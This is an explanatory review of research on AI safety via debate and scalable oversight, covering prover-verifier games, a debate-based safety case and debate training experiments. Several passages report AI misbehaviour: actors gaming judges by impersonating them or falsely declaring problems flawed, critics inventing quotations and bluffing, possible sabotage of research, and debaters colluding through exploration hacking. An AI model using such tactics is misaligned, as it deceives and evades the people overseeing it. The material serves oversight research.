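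Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test can prove that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements must be false, but it would need information about the factors to know which. If it could always tell, it could factor the number.

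Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular argument would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. Their experiments with physics questions worried them more. For every question they studied, they could construct a dishonest argument that, as far as they could tell, looked just like an honest one.

In their method, a debater defending an answer chooses a related claim that would be about 50% likely to be true if the answer were wrong, argues that the claim is true, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, about half of these claims will be false. This gives the debater plenty of false premises to support the answer, but neither the debater nor the opponent knows which ones are false.

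Distrusting long arguments doesn't solve the problem, because honest ones can be long too. Two of the honest physics arguments had around thirty steps when less than half of each was written out. If an argument needs all thirty of its steps and the judge is independently 99% sure of each, the judge can be only 74% sure of the conclusion. If one of the thirty steps is false, checking one at random has about a 3% chance of finding it. Whether or not a step is false, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says it probably has a flaw somewhere.

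Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for problems in MA, which is NP with a judge who may use randomness. So debate loses about as much of its theoretical power when Bob can't find the flaw as when he is rewarded for not looking for it. The only arguments that can still be trusted are those small enough to search completely and those that only a large number of flaws could overturn.

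### Writing out the whole argument

One way to deal with hidden flaws is to have Alice write out every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which Bob points to a mistake in the written argument and the judge checks only that step. Because the argument has polynomial length, Bob can search all of it. An honest debater can therefore win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

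One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study because of a flaw in its method and predicts that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, the developer asks a sample of people about that study alone. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

When human answers vary like this, the guarantee also assumes that small changes in those answers don't affect the conclusion too much. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to those changes. For some long arguments, K grows with the number of steps, and the method then saves no human judgements.

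In this version, Bob still looks for flaws in Alice's output after training. Nobody consults a human, but the developer trusts the output only if Bob finds no flaws.

The drawback is that Alice must produce the entire argument in a form that people could check, and both she and Bob must predict human judgements accurately. The essay *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the human-checkable version can be far too long to write, even when a model's own reasoning is short. For example, a model that writes software would have to document every line well enough to answer any possible objection in advance. Breaking the problem into parts and examining only a few would avoid this but bring back the hidden flaws.

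### Estimating instead of pointing

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) also breaks the problem into parts, but Bob doesn't have to find the false one. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

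Suppose Alice's argument depends on a hundred subclaims all being true, but exactly one is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false. He can also state that one of them is certainly false, so his estimates imply that the whole argument fails. To earn much, Alice would have to find an estimate that is badly wrong, but the obfuscation prevents this because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

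Unfortunately, Bob can treat a sound argument with a hundred necessary steps in the same way. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore needs an argument that is not too sensitive to small doubts. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the argument is ρ-stable when

P[ the conclusion changes ] ≤ ρ × ε

no matter how the errors are related. For the hundred-step argument, ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step can make the conclusion certain to fail. For a majority vote in which two thirds of the evidence points one way, ρ is only 4.

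If Alice has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims correctly, she can earn a positive payoff against any Bob. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so one late correction can outweigh her earlier losses. If she is dishonest, some Bob can keep her payoff low without using much more computation than she does. This second guarantee holds even for unstable arguments. When no stable argument exists, the method therefore rejects a true claim instead of trusting a false one, and the developer can see from Alice's low average payoff that training hasn't succeeded.

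The second guarantee is an average over many questions, so Alice may still lie successfully on a few. It also depends on Bob adapting to her strategy, which makes the result a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader. The bound on his computation grows by a factor of about 84 million as the number of subclaims rises from two to ten, so it is useful only if Alice divides each claim into a few parts. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the theorem that came from the original definition of stability. The equilibrium is also useful only if training finds it, and *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that training with a small language model led to degenerate strategies instead.

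### Penalising fragile arguments

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) proposed a simpler game for the same kinds of problem. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses at once, or choose a subclaim at random for the next round.

Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a topic support an assumption, and that 66 of them do. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob then has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error by checking one of the 66 at random. But if Alice claims that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, one error would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob might have only a 1-in-50 chance of finding it, so she would lose for relying on such a narrow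 margin.

The measure of sensitivity here, called fractional block sensitivity, is equivalent to the stability number ρ. It also tells Bob how often to pick each subclaim. If ρ is the limit on sensitivity and the debate has d levels, a false answer leads to a loss for Alice with probability at least

1 / ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three levels, each repetition has a 1 in 64 chance of catching the dishonest debater, so 200 repetitions would catch her about 96% of the time. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking the whole bottom level would mean checking 970,299 subclaims.

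This guarantee is stronger than one that holds only on average, because it applies to each question. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does, so Bob doesn't need to tailor his strategy to Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they haven't tested it on trained models.

The assumptions are still demanding. Everyone must agree in advance on how the subclaims determine the main claim. An honest Alice must find a robust way to divide each claim and must know the answers to the parts, and the human must judge correctly at the end.

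Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. When every way of dividing the problem has sensitivity of at least ρ at each level, any method needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgements. A proof that depends on all of a thousand lemmas therefore takes many human judgements to check this way, however honest Alice is. The same is true of counting primes by halves, because both halves must be right, which makes ρ equal to 2. With four levels, Bob has a 1-in-16 chance, the same as if he guessed.

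Bob can play his part in this game without wanting to win. He measures the sensitivity of Alice's argument and draws a subclaim at random, which a trusted program could do just as well. Competition is more valuable when Bob knows something that the program doesn't, such as which half of the range has the false count. He can then reach the error in a hundred steps, whereas random checks would almost never find it. Li and colleagues leave open whether a debate could use such knowledge without becoming vulnerable again to flaws that Bob can't find.

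## What does each setup assume about the judge and the incentives?

The table shows several differences between ACC-Collab, the cooperative training method of Estornell and colleagues, and the zero-sum debate game of Irving and colleagues.

| | ACC-Collab | Zero-sum debate |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | A label | A judge's verdict |
| Judge | None; a program compares the final answer with the label | A person or model that may know much less than the debaters but can settle the point they end up disputing |
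| What the second model gains by exposing an error | A reward, if the actor then gives the right answer | A win, if the judge accepts the objection |
| Changing position | Allowed, and necessary when the first answer is wrong | Counts as a defeat |
| Discussion after training | Runs for every question | Optional, because training targets the opening answer |
| Typical failure | The pair agrees on a wrong answer, or its skill doesn't carry over to questions without labels | A misleading argument wins over the judge, or a flaw stays hidden |

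Most of these differences come from whether the models' rewards are shared or opposed, and whether a label or the judge's verdict determines those rewards. These two choices give four possible setups.

| | Label sets the reward | Verdict sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | ACC-Collab | Two partners who earn a reward for convincing a judge |
| Opposed | Prover-verifier games, in part | Zero-sum debate |

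In a prover-verifier game, one model writes solutions and another learns to tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

### Silence or rebuttal

Suppose the actor gives a wrong answer and the critic knows why it is wrong. The judge accepts the answer 70% of the time if the critic stays silent and 30% of the time if the critic rebuts it. All numbers in this example are invented.

If both models earn a point when the judge accepts the answer, the critic can expect 0.7 points from silence and 0.3 from a rebuttal, so exposing the error lowers its expected score by 0.4 points. If the critic instead earns a point when the judge rejects the answer, it can expect 0.3 points from silence and 0.7 from the same rebuttal to the same judge, so exposing the error raises its expected score by 0.4 points.

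Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used opposed rewards of this kind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which here means a judge model's verdicts. The researchers sampled the judge's verdict eight times, then gave the actor a reward of r, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour the actor, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The rewards add up to one instead of zero, but the incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game.

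When the actor and critic share a reward set by a label, the critic's expected reward for staying silent is 0 if the actor would keep its wrong answer. If a rebuttal would persuade the actor to switch to the right answer 40% of the time, the critic's expected reward for rebutting is 0.4 points. The judge's 70% and 30% no longer matter because no judge is involved.

The critic also has to decide whether to object when the actor is right. Suppose a false objection lowers the judge's chance of accepting the right answer from 60% to 50%, and makes the actor abandon that answer 10% of the time. The table gives the critic's expected reward. In the last row, the critic earns a point when the actor's final answer doesn't match the label.

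| Critic's reward | Actor wrong: silence | Actor wrong: rebuttal | Actor right: silence | Actor right: false objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, verdict | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Opposed, verdict | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Shared, label | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Opposed, label | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |

Only the shared reward with a label gives the critic a reason both to challenge wrong answers and to leave right ones alone. In zero-sum debate, the critic does better by objecting whether the answer is right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues saw this happen even though they instructed the critic in their standard prompt to confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training.

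Zero-sum debate therefore relies on what the actor learns from expecting an objection, rather than on the critic being fair. If the critic will object to either answer, the actor's expected reward is 0.5 for the right answer and 0.3 for the wrong one, so it should learn to give the right one. Two partners who share a reward for convincing the judge get the most, 0.7, when the actor gives the wrong answer and the critic stays silent. Letting the actor change its answer wouldn't raise their reward, because switching to the right answer would lower it to at most 0.6. Sharing a reward therefore favors the most convincing answer, which is only sometimes the right one.

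The example also shows what zero-sum debate needs from the judge:

P[ judge accepts a right answer after the best objection ] > P[ judge accepts a wrong answer after the best rebuttal ]

If false objections lowered the judge's acceptance of the right answer to 25%, the actor would do better giving the wrong answer, which the judge accepts 30% of the time. This is one way to quantify Irving and colleagues' claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

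A developer who has labels could also reward the critic whenever the judge's verdict is correct. In the example, when the answer is wrong, the critic could then expect 0.7 from rebutting it and 0.3 from staying silent. When the answer is right, it could expect 0.5 from objecting and 0.6 from staying silent, so it does best by objecting only to the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues tried this reward with a fixed set of solutions, and the critic learned slowly. The same model learned to classify the solutions accurately as right or wrong when they trained it only to do that, so it was able to spot errors. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy. A reward that creates good incentives may still be hard to learn from if it depends on changing a judge's verdict.

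### Prover-verifier games

If a label sets the rewards and the critic's reward is opposed to the actor's, the critic gains whenever the actor ends up wrong. This gives it an incentive to mislead the actor, so it would be a bad adviser, but it can be a useful opponent in training.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained one large model to play two roles on grade-school maths problems. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that convince a smaller model, the verifier, while the sneaky prover tries to convince it with wrong ones. The verifier learns from labels to score correct solutions above wrong ones.

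The players' interests in this game are only partly opposed. The helpful prover and the verifier both do well when correct solutions score highly, while the sneaky prover does well only when the verifier makes mistakes. This isn't a debate, because the provers don't reply to each other and the verifier doesn't compare their solutions side by side.

Each prover's reward depends on whether its solution is correct and on the verifier's score. The verifier scores several solutions to the same problem. If a solution scores above their average, its reward is the difference when it suits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and the negative of that difference when it doesn't. Every other solution gets −1. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions that score 3, 2, 0 and −1, so the average is 1. If the first is correct and the second is incorrect,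 they get 2 and −1. The other two get −1 even if they are correct. If the sneaky prover had written the same four solutions, the first would get −2 and the second 1.

The helpful prover therefore has to be right and write something that a weaker model can check, whereas in ACC-Collab being right is enough.

Each round of training starts with a new verifier, which learns from earlier provers' solutions, half of them right and half wrong. The provers then train against it. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and the helpful prover became more accurate. People given 45 seconds per solution also checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds.

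Kirchner and colleagues compared this with training a model only to get the right answer. That model became more accurate than the helpful prover, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. Training only on correctness rewards a right answer even if no one can follow the explanation. This matters for cooperative training if a person later has to rely on the discussion to judge an answer that has no label.

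The verifier also had to have between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute for the method to work. Training became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth, perhaps because a model that weak can't check the solutions at all. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, although they may also have chosen poor training settings for these sizes.

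Another experiment rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. This resembles rewarding two partners for convincing a judge when no critic argues against them. Each round ended when fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right, and the developer then used labels to train the next verifier on the prover's output. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, and the prover failed to fool some of them within 8,000 training steps. The verifier's score therefore became a safer reward, but only because the developer had labels for correcting the verifier.

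The training also departs from the theory of these games. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, with idealised provers, the game is at a verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts all of them and rejects every wrong solution. The proof requires that a prover always earn more for a solution that suits its role than for one that doesn't. The reward that worked best breaks this rule. If the helpful prover gives a wrong solution that scores half a point above average, it loses only half a point, while a right solution that scores below average loses a whole point. A reward that followed the rule led to worse training.

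*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes prover-verifier games and debate in a single framework, where a weaker verifier exchanges messages with one or more untrusted provers. The verifier learns from labelled examples how to conduct the exchange. Labels can therefore influence a debate through the judge, even if the debaters are rewarded only for verdicts. Irving and colleagues also trained the judge in their pixel game on labelled digits, but they kept it fixed during the debates. They warned that training the judge and the debaters together would be a particularly bad test, because it would assume knowledge of the truth that the debate is supposed to uncover.

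Hammond and Adam-Day also distinguish a verifier that is rarely wrong on average from one that is unlikely to be fooled by any particular input. A verifier with a low average error can still be fooled every time by a few wrong solutions, and a prover rewarded according to the verifier's verdicts has an incentive to find them.

### When the labels run out

Cooperative training needs either labels for the questions that matter or skills that carry over from questions with labels. Kirchner and colleagues face the same problem with prover-verifier games. They expect that training on varied questions could help the skill carry over to areas without labels, but they used only one dataset and didn't test this.

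The critic's skill might not carry over because the critic learns to make whatever criticisms move the actor towards the labelled answer. In arithmetic, that may mean recomputing a sum. In a research plan, the main error could be a missing comparison or an unjustified assumption, which a critic that had learned to recheck sums would miss. A developer could test for this by training on one labelled subject and measuring accuracy on another. The test could give a clear warning of failure, but success would be only indirect evidence about questions without labels, where nobody can measure accuracy in the same way.

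Zero-sum debate avoids part of this problem because the developer can train the debaters directly on questions without labels. But the developer still needs a reason to trust the verdicts on those questions. Kenton and colleagues used no labels in their debate training, but they chose maths problems so they could measure the results against labels. They call transfer to areas without checkable answers the most critical open question, and warn that a judge may find it much harder there to tell plausible arguments from sound ones.

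Cooperative training depends on the models' skill carrying over to new questions, while zero-sum debate needs the judge to remain reliable on them. Zero-sum debate has a practical advantage once the models are in use, because the developer can keep training them on the judge's verdicts on new questions, whereas training on labels has to stop when the labels run out.

### Following the decisive point

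A debate judge doesn't need to understand the whole subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater says that a certain lemma contains the first mistake. The debaters narrow the dispute until they agree on three statements about objects called functors and disagree only about whether a conclusion follows from them. A judge who has never heard of functors could still check that step. Because the debater had to name the first mistake, it can't move on to another lemma if this accusation fails.

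Irving and colleagues don't know whether people can do this reliably, or whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but isn't. A debater could also use a term in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the last disputed claim wouldn't notice. Some forms of debate use cross-examination to catch such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

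The way an argument is presented can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. When one side used devices such as jargon, padding or fallacies, verdicts moved towards it by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study included only debates in which the device had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

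In the invented example, a shift of that size would leave the actor with almost no reason to prefer the right answer if only the dishonest side used such devices. The judge would accept the wrong answer after a rebuttal about 39% of the time instead of 30%, and the right answer after a false objection about 41% of the time instead of 50%. If both sides used them, the effects might partly cancel out.

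A developer also can't assume that one kind of judge will respond like another. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate made human judges more accurate but gave AI judges no comparable gain in most settings. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped an AI judge only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

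### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system can be used safely in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what a developer would have to show if it relied on debate training. The example is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works for about twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection and produces a paper, and then the developer resets the data centre.

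The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near that equilibrium, the agent is wrong in only a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim needs a debate that defeats obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find. The known ways to do this also need stability, meaning that small doubts about the parts of an argument don't overturn its conclusion. The judge must also be good enough. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out over training, so they worry about systematic ones. They also plan for a model to stand in for the human judges, so the developer must show that this model predicts people's judgements accurately and doesn't deliberately misrepresent them.

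Debate training is meant to improve the opening answer, but in this safety case the debates continue during deployment. To keep the error rate low, the developer holds debates about the agent's answers and actions and retrains the agent on the verdicts. As a separate check, the finished paper is debated several times and accepted only if it passes every time.

The fourth claim restricts the method to settings where a few bad actions do little damage, so the argument doesn't cover uses in which a single one could be disastrous. If the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, it would take two bad actions on average and would probably fail at a sabotage that needed fifty. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each error is as harmful as it could be. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from building on earlier errors, but they acknowledge that separate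 runs of one model might still coordinate without communicating.

Buhl and colleagues didn't think a developer could make a strong case of this kind with 2025 techniques. They had prover-estimator debate in mind. Li and colleagues have since proposed a game with stronger guarantees, which could make the first two claims easier to defend, but nobody has yet shown that training will find the game's honest strategies.

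### Reaching equilibrium without a truce

A reward can only reinforce behavior that a model tries. In the invented example, a critic that never rebuts earns 0.3 points and never receives the 0.7 that a rebuttal would earn, so training can't reinforce rebutting. If it rebuts in one debate out of a hundred, training can make rebuttals more frequent.

Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a capable model might deliberately avoid some strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. Two debaters could then keep a truce in which neither exposes the other's lies. A truce is not an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, because either debater would earn more by breaking it, but training could stay there if neither ever tried breaking it. With a shared reward for convincing the judge, a truce can be an equilibrium, because a debater that exposes the other's lies loses reward.

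Repeating a zero-sum debate doesn't by itself give the debaters a reason to make deals, because one's gain is the other's loss and no arrangement can earn both of them more. Irving and colleagues point out that this would change if a debater hacked the system so that both sides always won. It would also change if the debaters shared a goal despite their opposed rewards, such as preventing either of them from being corrected.

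The two debaters are often the same model, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, which makes this worry harder to dismiss. Irving and colleagues favour using one model for both sides because it keeps them evenly matched, and a much stronger debater could tell lies the other can't refute. But two copies of a model may miss the same errors, and if they share a goal, each can predict what the other will do.

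Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence it wasn't holding back better strategies. They list several other ideas but say nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model has explored enough, which they consider a major gap in the safety case.

Kenton and colleagues ran a simpler check by matching actors and critics from slightly different points in training. Later actors did better than earlier ones against the same critic for roughly the first 40% of training, and later critics did better than earlier ones against the same actor for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither side improved consistently, and there were no obvious cycles. One would expect these results near an equilibrium, but also if both models had stopped finding new strategies.

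Even two debaters close to equilibrium might not be honest. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who fall slightly short of optimal play will miss some arguments without trying to mislead, but they admit that this is far from a solid argument. In ACC-Collab, when a critic lets a wrong answer stand, both models usually lose their reward. Training therefore discourages them from agreeing not to challenge each other, without relying on a judge to notice, but only on questions with labels.

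## How well does opposition work with a weaker judge?

To test zero-sum debate, researchers need a judge who knows less than the debaters, and labels that only the researchers see. Some create this gap by hiding a text from the judge. Others show the judge everything but choose a less capable model. Debate has usually looked better when the text is hidden, so results from hidden-text experiments can overstate how much opposition helps a less capable judge.

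### Training debaters on a hidden story

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate copies of itself about short stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater had to defend the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one, whereas Irving and colleagues' game doesn't require either side to argue for a falsehood. Each debater gave an opening speech, read its opponent's, and then gave a second speech.

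The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model that had first learned to imitate transcripts of earlier debates. In the main stage of training, the model wrote two versions of a speech and the debate continued from both. Each version's reward was the judge's average confidence, at the end of the debate, in the side the speech supported. ACC-Collab uses similar continuations, called rollouts, but checks the final answer against a label.

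Both methods then use DPO, but Arnesen and colleagues' version also takes account of how much better one speech is than the other. If two speeches earn rewards r₁ and r₂, training aims for

P[ first speech preferred ] = σ( 7 × (r₁ − r₂) )

If the judge is 70% confident after the first speech and 50% confident after the second, the target is 80%. If the figures are 55% and 50%, the target is only 59%, so a near tie has little effect on the model.

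The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% before this stage to 67% after it. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate in debates between two copies of the trained model than in debates between two copies of the earlier model. The judge hadn't changed, and the debaters' rewards didn't depend on labels. Training a consultant also made it more persuasive, but didn't make the judge more accurate.

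To find out why consultancy helped less, Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger versions of it. The figures below are the judge's average accuracies over the course of training.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
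| A debate | 77% |

They give three reasons for debate's advantage. A judge who hears one consultant doesn't know how strong the case for the other answer is. A judge who hears two consultants separately can't compare their arguments directly. And a consultant that trains without an opponent can learn tricks that would look weak next to an opponent's speech. After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, while the consultant quoted less and mostly repeated itself in its second speech. The debaters' success also carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o, much better than the consultants' did.

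With one speech per side, neither debater could reply to the other, yet verdicts were just as accurate as with two. Rebuttal is therefore not one of the three reasons. Irving and colleagues' argument depends on one debater exposing the other's mistakes, so this experiment is better evidence for hearing both sides than for that mechanism.

### Why a hidden text flatters debate

Arnesen and colleagues borrowed much of their design from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which tested debaters without training them on verdicts. The judges in that earlier study chose between two answers about a story they couldn't read.

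| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The unaided AI judge was guessing, so any relevant quotation could help it. A program also marked the quotations that matched the story exactly, and Khan and colleagues told the judge to trust only those. The debaters could quote selectively, like the players in the pixel game, but they couldn't pass off an invented quotation as real. A supervisor assessing a difficult proof has no similar tool for checking what the debaters say.

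In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates on nine tasks to test whether the benefit extended beyond texts hidden from the judge. When only the debaters could read an article, debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate than answering alone, though giving the judge the article worked better still. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, as in maths and logic, debate helped a little or not at all. On the text-only tasks of this kind, a judge as capable as the debaters did worse after reading a debate than when answering alone.

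Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) looked only at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it preferred, the judge found the consultant about equally convincing whether that answer was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong answers and a little worse at accepting right ones.

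These tests used models without debate training, so they couldn't show what happens when a debater has thousands of training steps to find a judge's weaknesses.

### Training with nothing hidden

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported the experiment on reward hacking. They trained the debaters and hid only the debaters' private reasoning from the judge. The actor and the critic were one model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted differently for each role. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The questions resembled those in the AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the test questions. The actor started slightly below that rate but soon exceeded it.

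The table compares debate with two other ways of training the same actor, on the judge's verdicts without a critic and on labels. It gives each method's highest accuracy on questions outside the training set.

| Who trains | What sets the actor's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Actor alone | Verdict on the solution | 72.6% |
| Actor and critic | Verdict on the solution and the critic's objection | 74.7% |
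| Actor alone | Label | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on verdicts and training on labels:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The labels still gave the best result, without any discussion. The two-point difference between the other methods comes from only three training runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak was higher at 99.9%, but acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

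The critic helped more after accuracy peaked. It kept the actor's accuracy close to its highest level, whereas without a critic accuracy fell even as the actor's reward kept rising. A developer with no labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays accurate is more useful than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

To track the hacking, Kenton and colleagues measured how well the verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts a right answers and b wrong ones, and rejects c right answers and d wrong ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient is

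MCC = (ad − bc) / √( (a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d) )

The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. In an invented example, the actor gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. At first the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.69. Later it accepts 67 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. The actor now wins 91 times instead of 69, but the MCC has dropped to 0.25.

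Without a critic, the real judge's MCC fell steadily. The actor learned to declare problems flawed, write in an authoritative tone, and insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained impersonation. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debates, MCC stayed stable for much longer. The actor still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the other tricks.

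Such tricks may also spread easily. Rewards on training questions and new ones differed much less when they came from a judge than when they came from labels. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, whereas a mathematical skill may help with only a few. If so, the actor could learn a habit that works on almost all questions from just a few on which the judge is easy to fool.

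When the judge chose the better of two solutions by the same actor, the actor learned to fool it even faster. Seeing two solutions is therefore not enough if neither side has a reason to look for the other's errors.

### A weaker judge and a contrary prompt

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, and hacking began sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the actor reply to the critic helped more. When the actor could reply, the weakened judge supported almost the same accuracy as the standard judge did without a reply. The reply did not help the standard judge.

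Training improved the opening answers but made much of the argument about them worse. In the transcripts with the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the actor's solution or falsely claimed that the actor had misread the question. The actor used capital letters in its reply and accused the critic in turn.

In another test, the prompt told the actor to give a wrong answer. Its accuracy started much lower, and some early solutions revealed the instruction, for example "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training on verdicts, the actor still reached about the same peak accuracy as under the usual instructions, with or without a critic. Evidently, it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. This is a mild test, because an instruction is easier to override than an aim the model has learned.

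### When the critic fools the judge

Another group ran a similar experiment in 2026, with a different result. They trained Qwen3-30B as both actor and critic on competition maths, with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. The actor became more accurate and outperformed one trained on verdicts without a critic. But the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, whether or not it had found a mistake, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct in the first and condemn it in the second, when the actor could no longer reply.

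The actor kept improving even as the verdicts got worse because this training compares several answers to the same question and favors those the judge rejects least often. In an invented example, if the judge accepts 15% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a right answer still gets three times as much reward on average. The actor can keep learning until the critic's attacks make the two acceptance rates equal.

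Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the questions. The other group's model could already solve most of its problems, so that group limited each message to 768 tokens to make the task harder. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, both the actor and the critic still had a lot of maths to learn. A critic that can improve by finding more real mistakes may have less need to bluff.

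This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Kenton and colleagues' own critic behaved similarly at first. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. The actor's accuracy then collapsed, they report in a companion post. They prevented this by limiting objections to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing the critic for going over. The other group allowed several times as many words and used a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues found that their critic's bluffing was worst when they weakened the judge. When the other group used the debaters' own model as the judge, rejections of right answers still rose, but more slowly. The length limit and the stronger judge may explain as much of the difference as the harder questions do. Neither group compared easier questions with harder ones, and the other group reported only one run for each combination of method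 and judge.

Kenton and colleagues don't need the critic to be honest, because they plan to keep only the actor's opening answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues the case as strongly as possible whatever the truth. On this view, a false objection does no harm if it makes the actor write a better answer. But if the critic can always win by bluffing, the actor has no reason to be right, and a critic with only 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. The critic also has an advantage because it can tailor its objection to the actor's solution, while the actor has to prepare for any objection.

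### Does the critic need to compete?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to test whether the critic's training matters. For each question, it had one model write 50 solutions, 50 objections to each solution and 20 replies to each objection. A weaker judge scored every branch. Instead of training the actor, the researchers drew n solutions at random and kept the one that did best with the judge. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom out of 50, the chance of choosing it is

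(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ

The judge's favourite gets an 18% chance with n = 10, up from 2% with n = 1. The researchers could strengthen the critic separately by choosing the objections that most lowered the actor's score.

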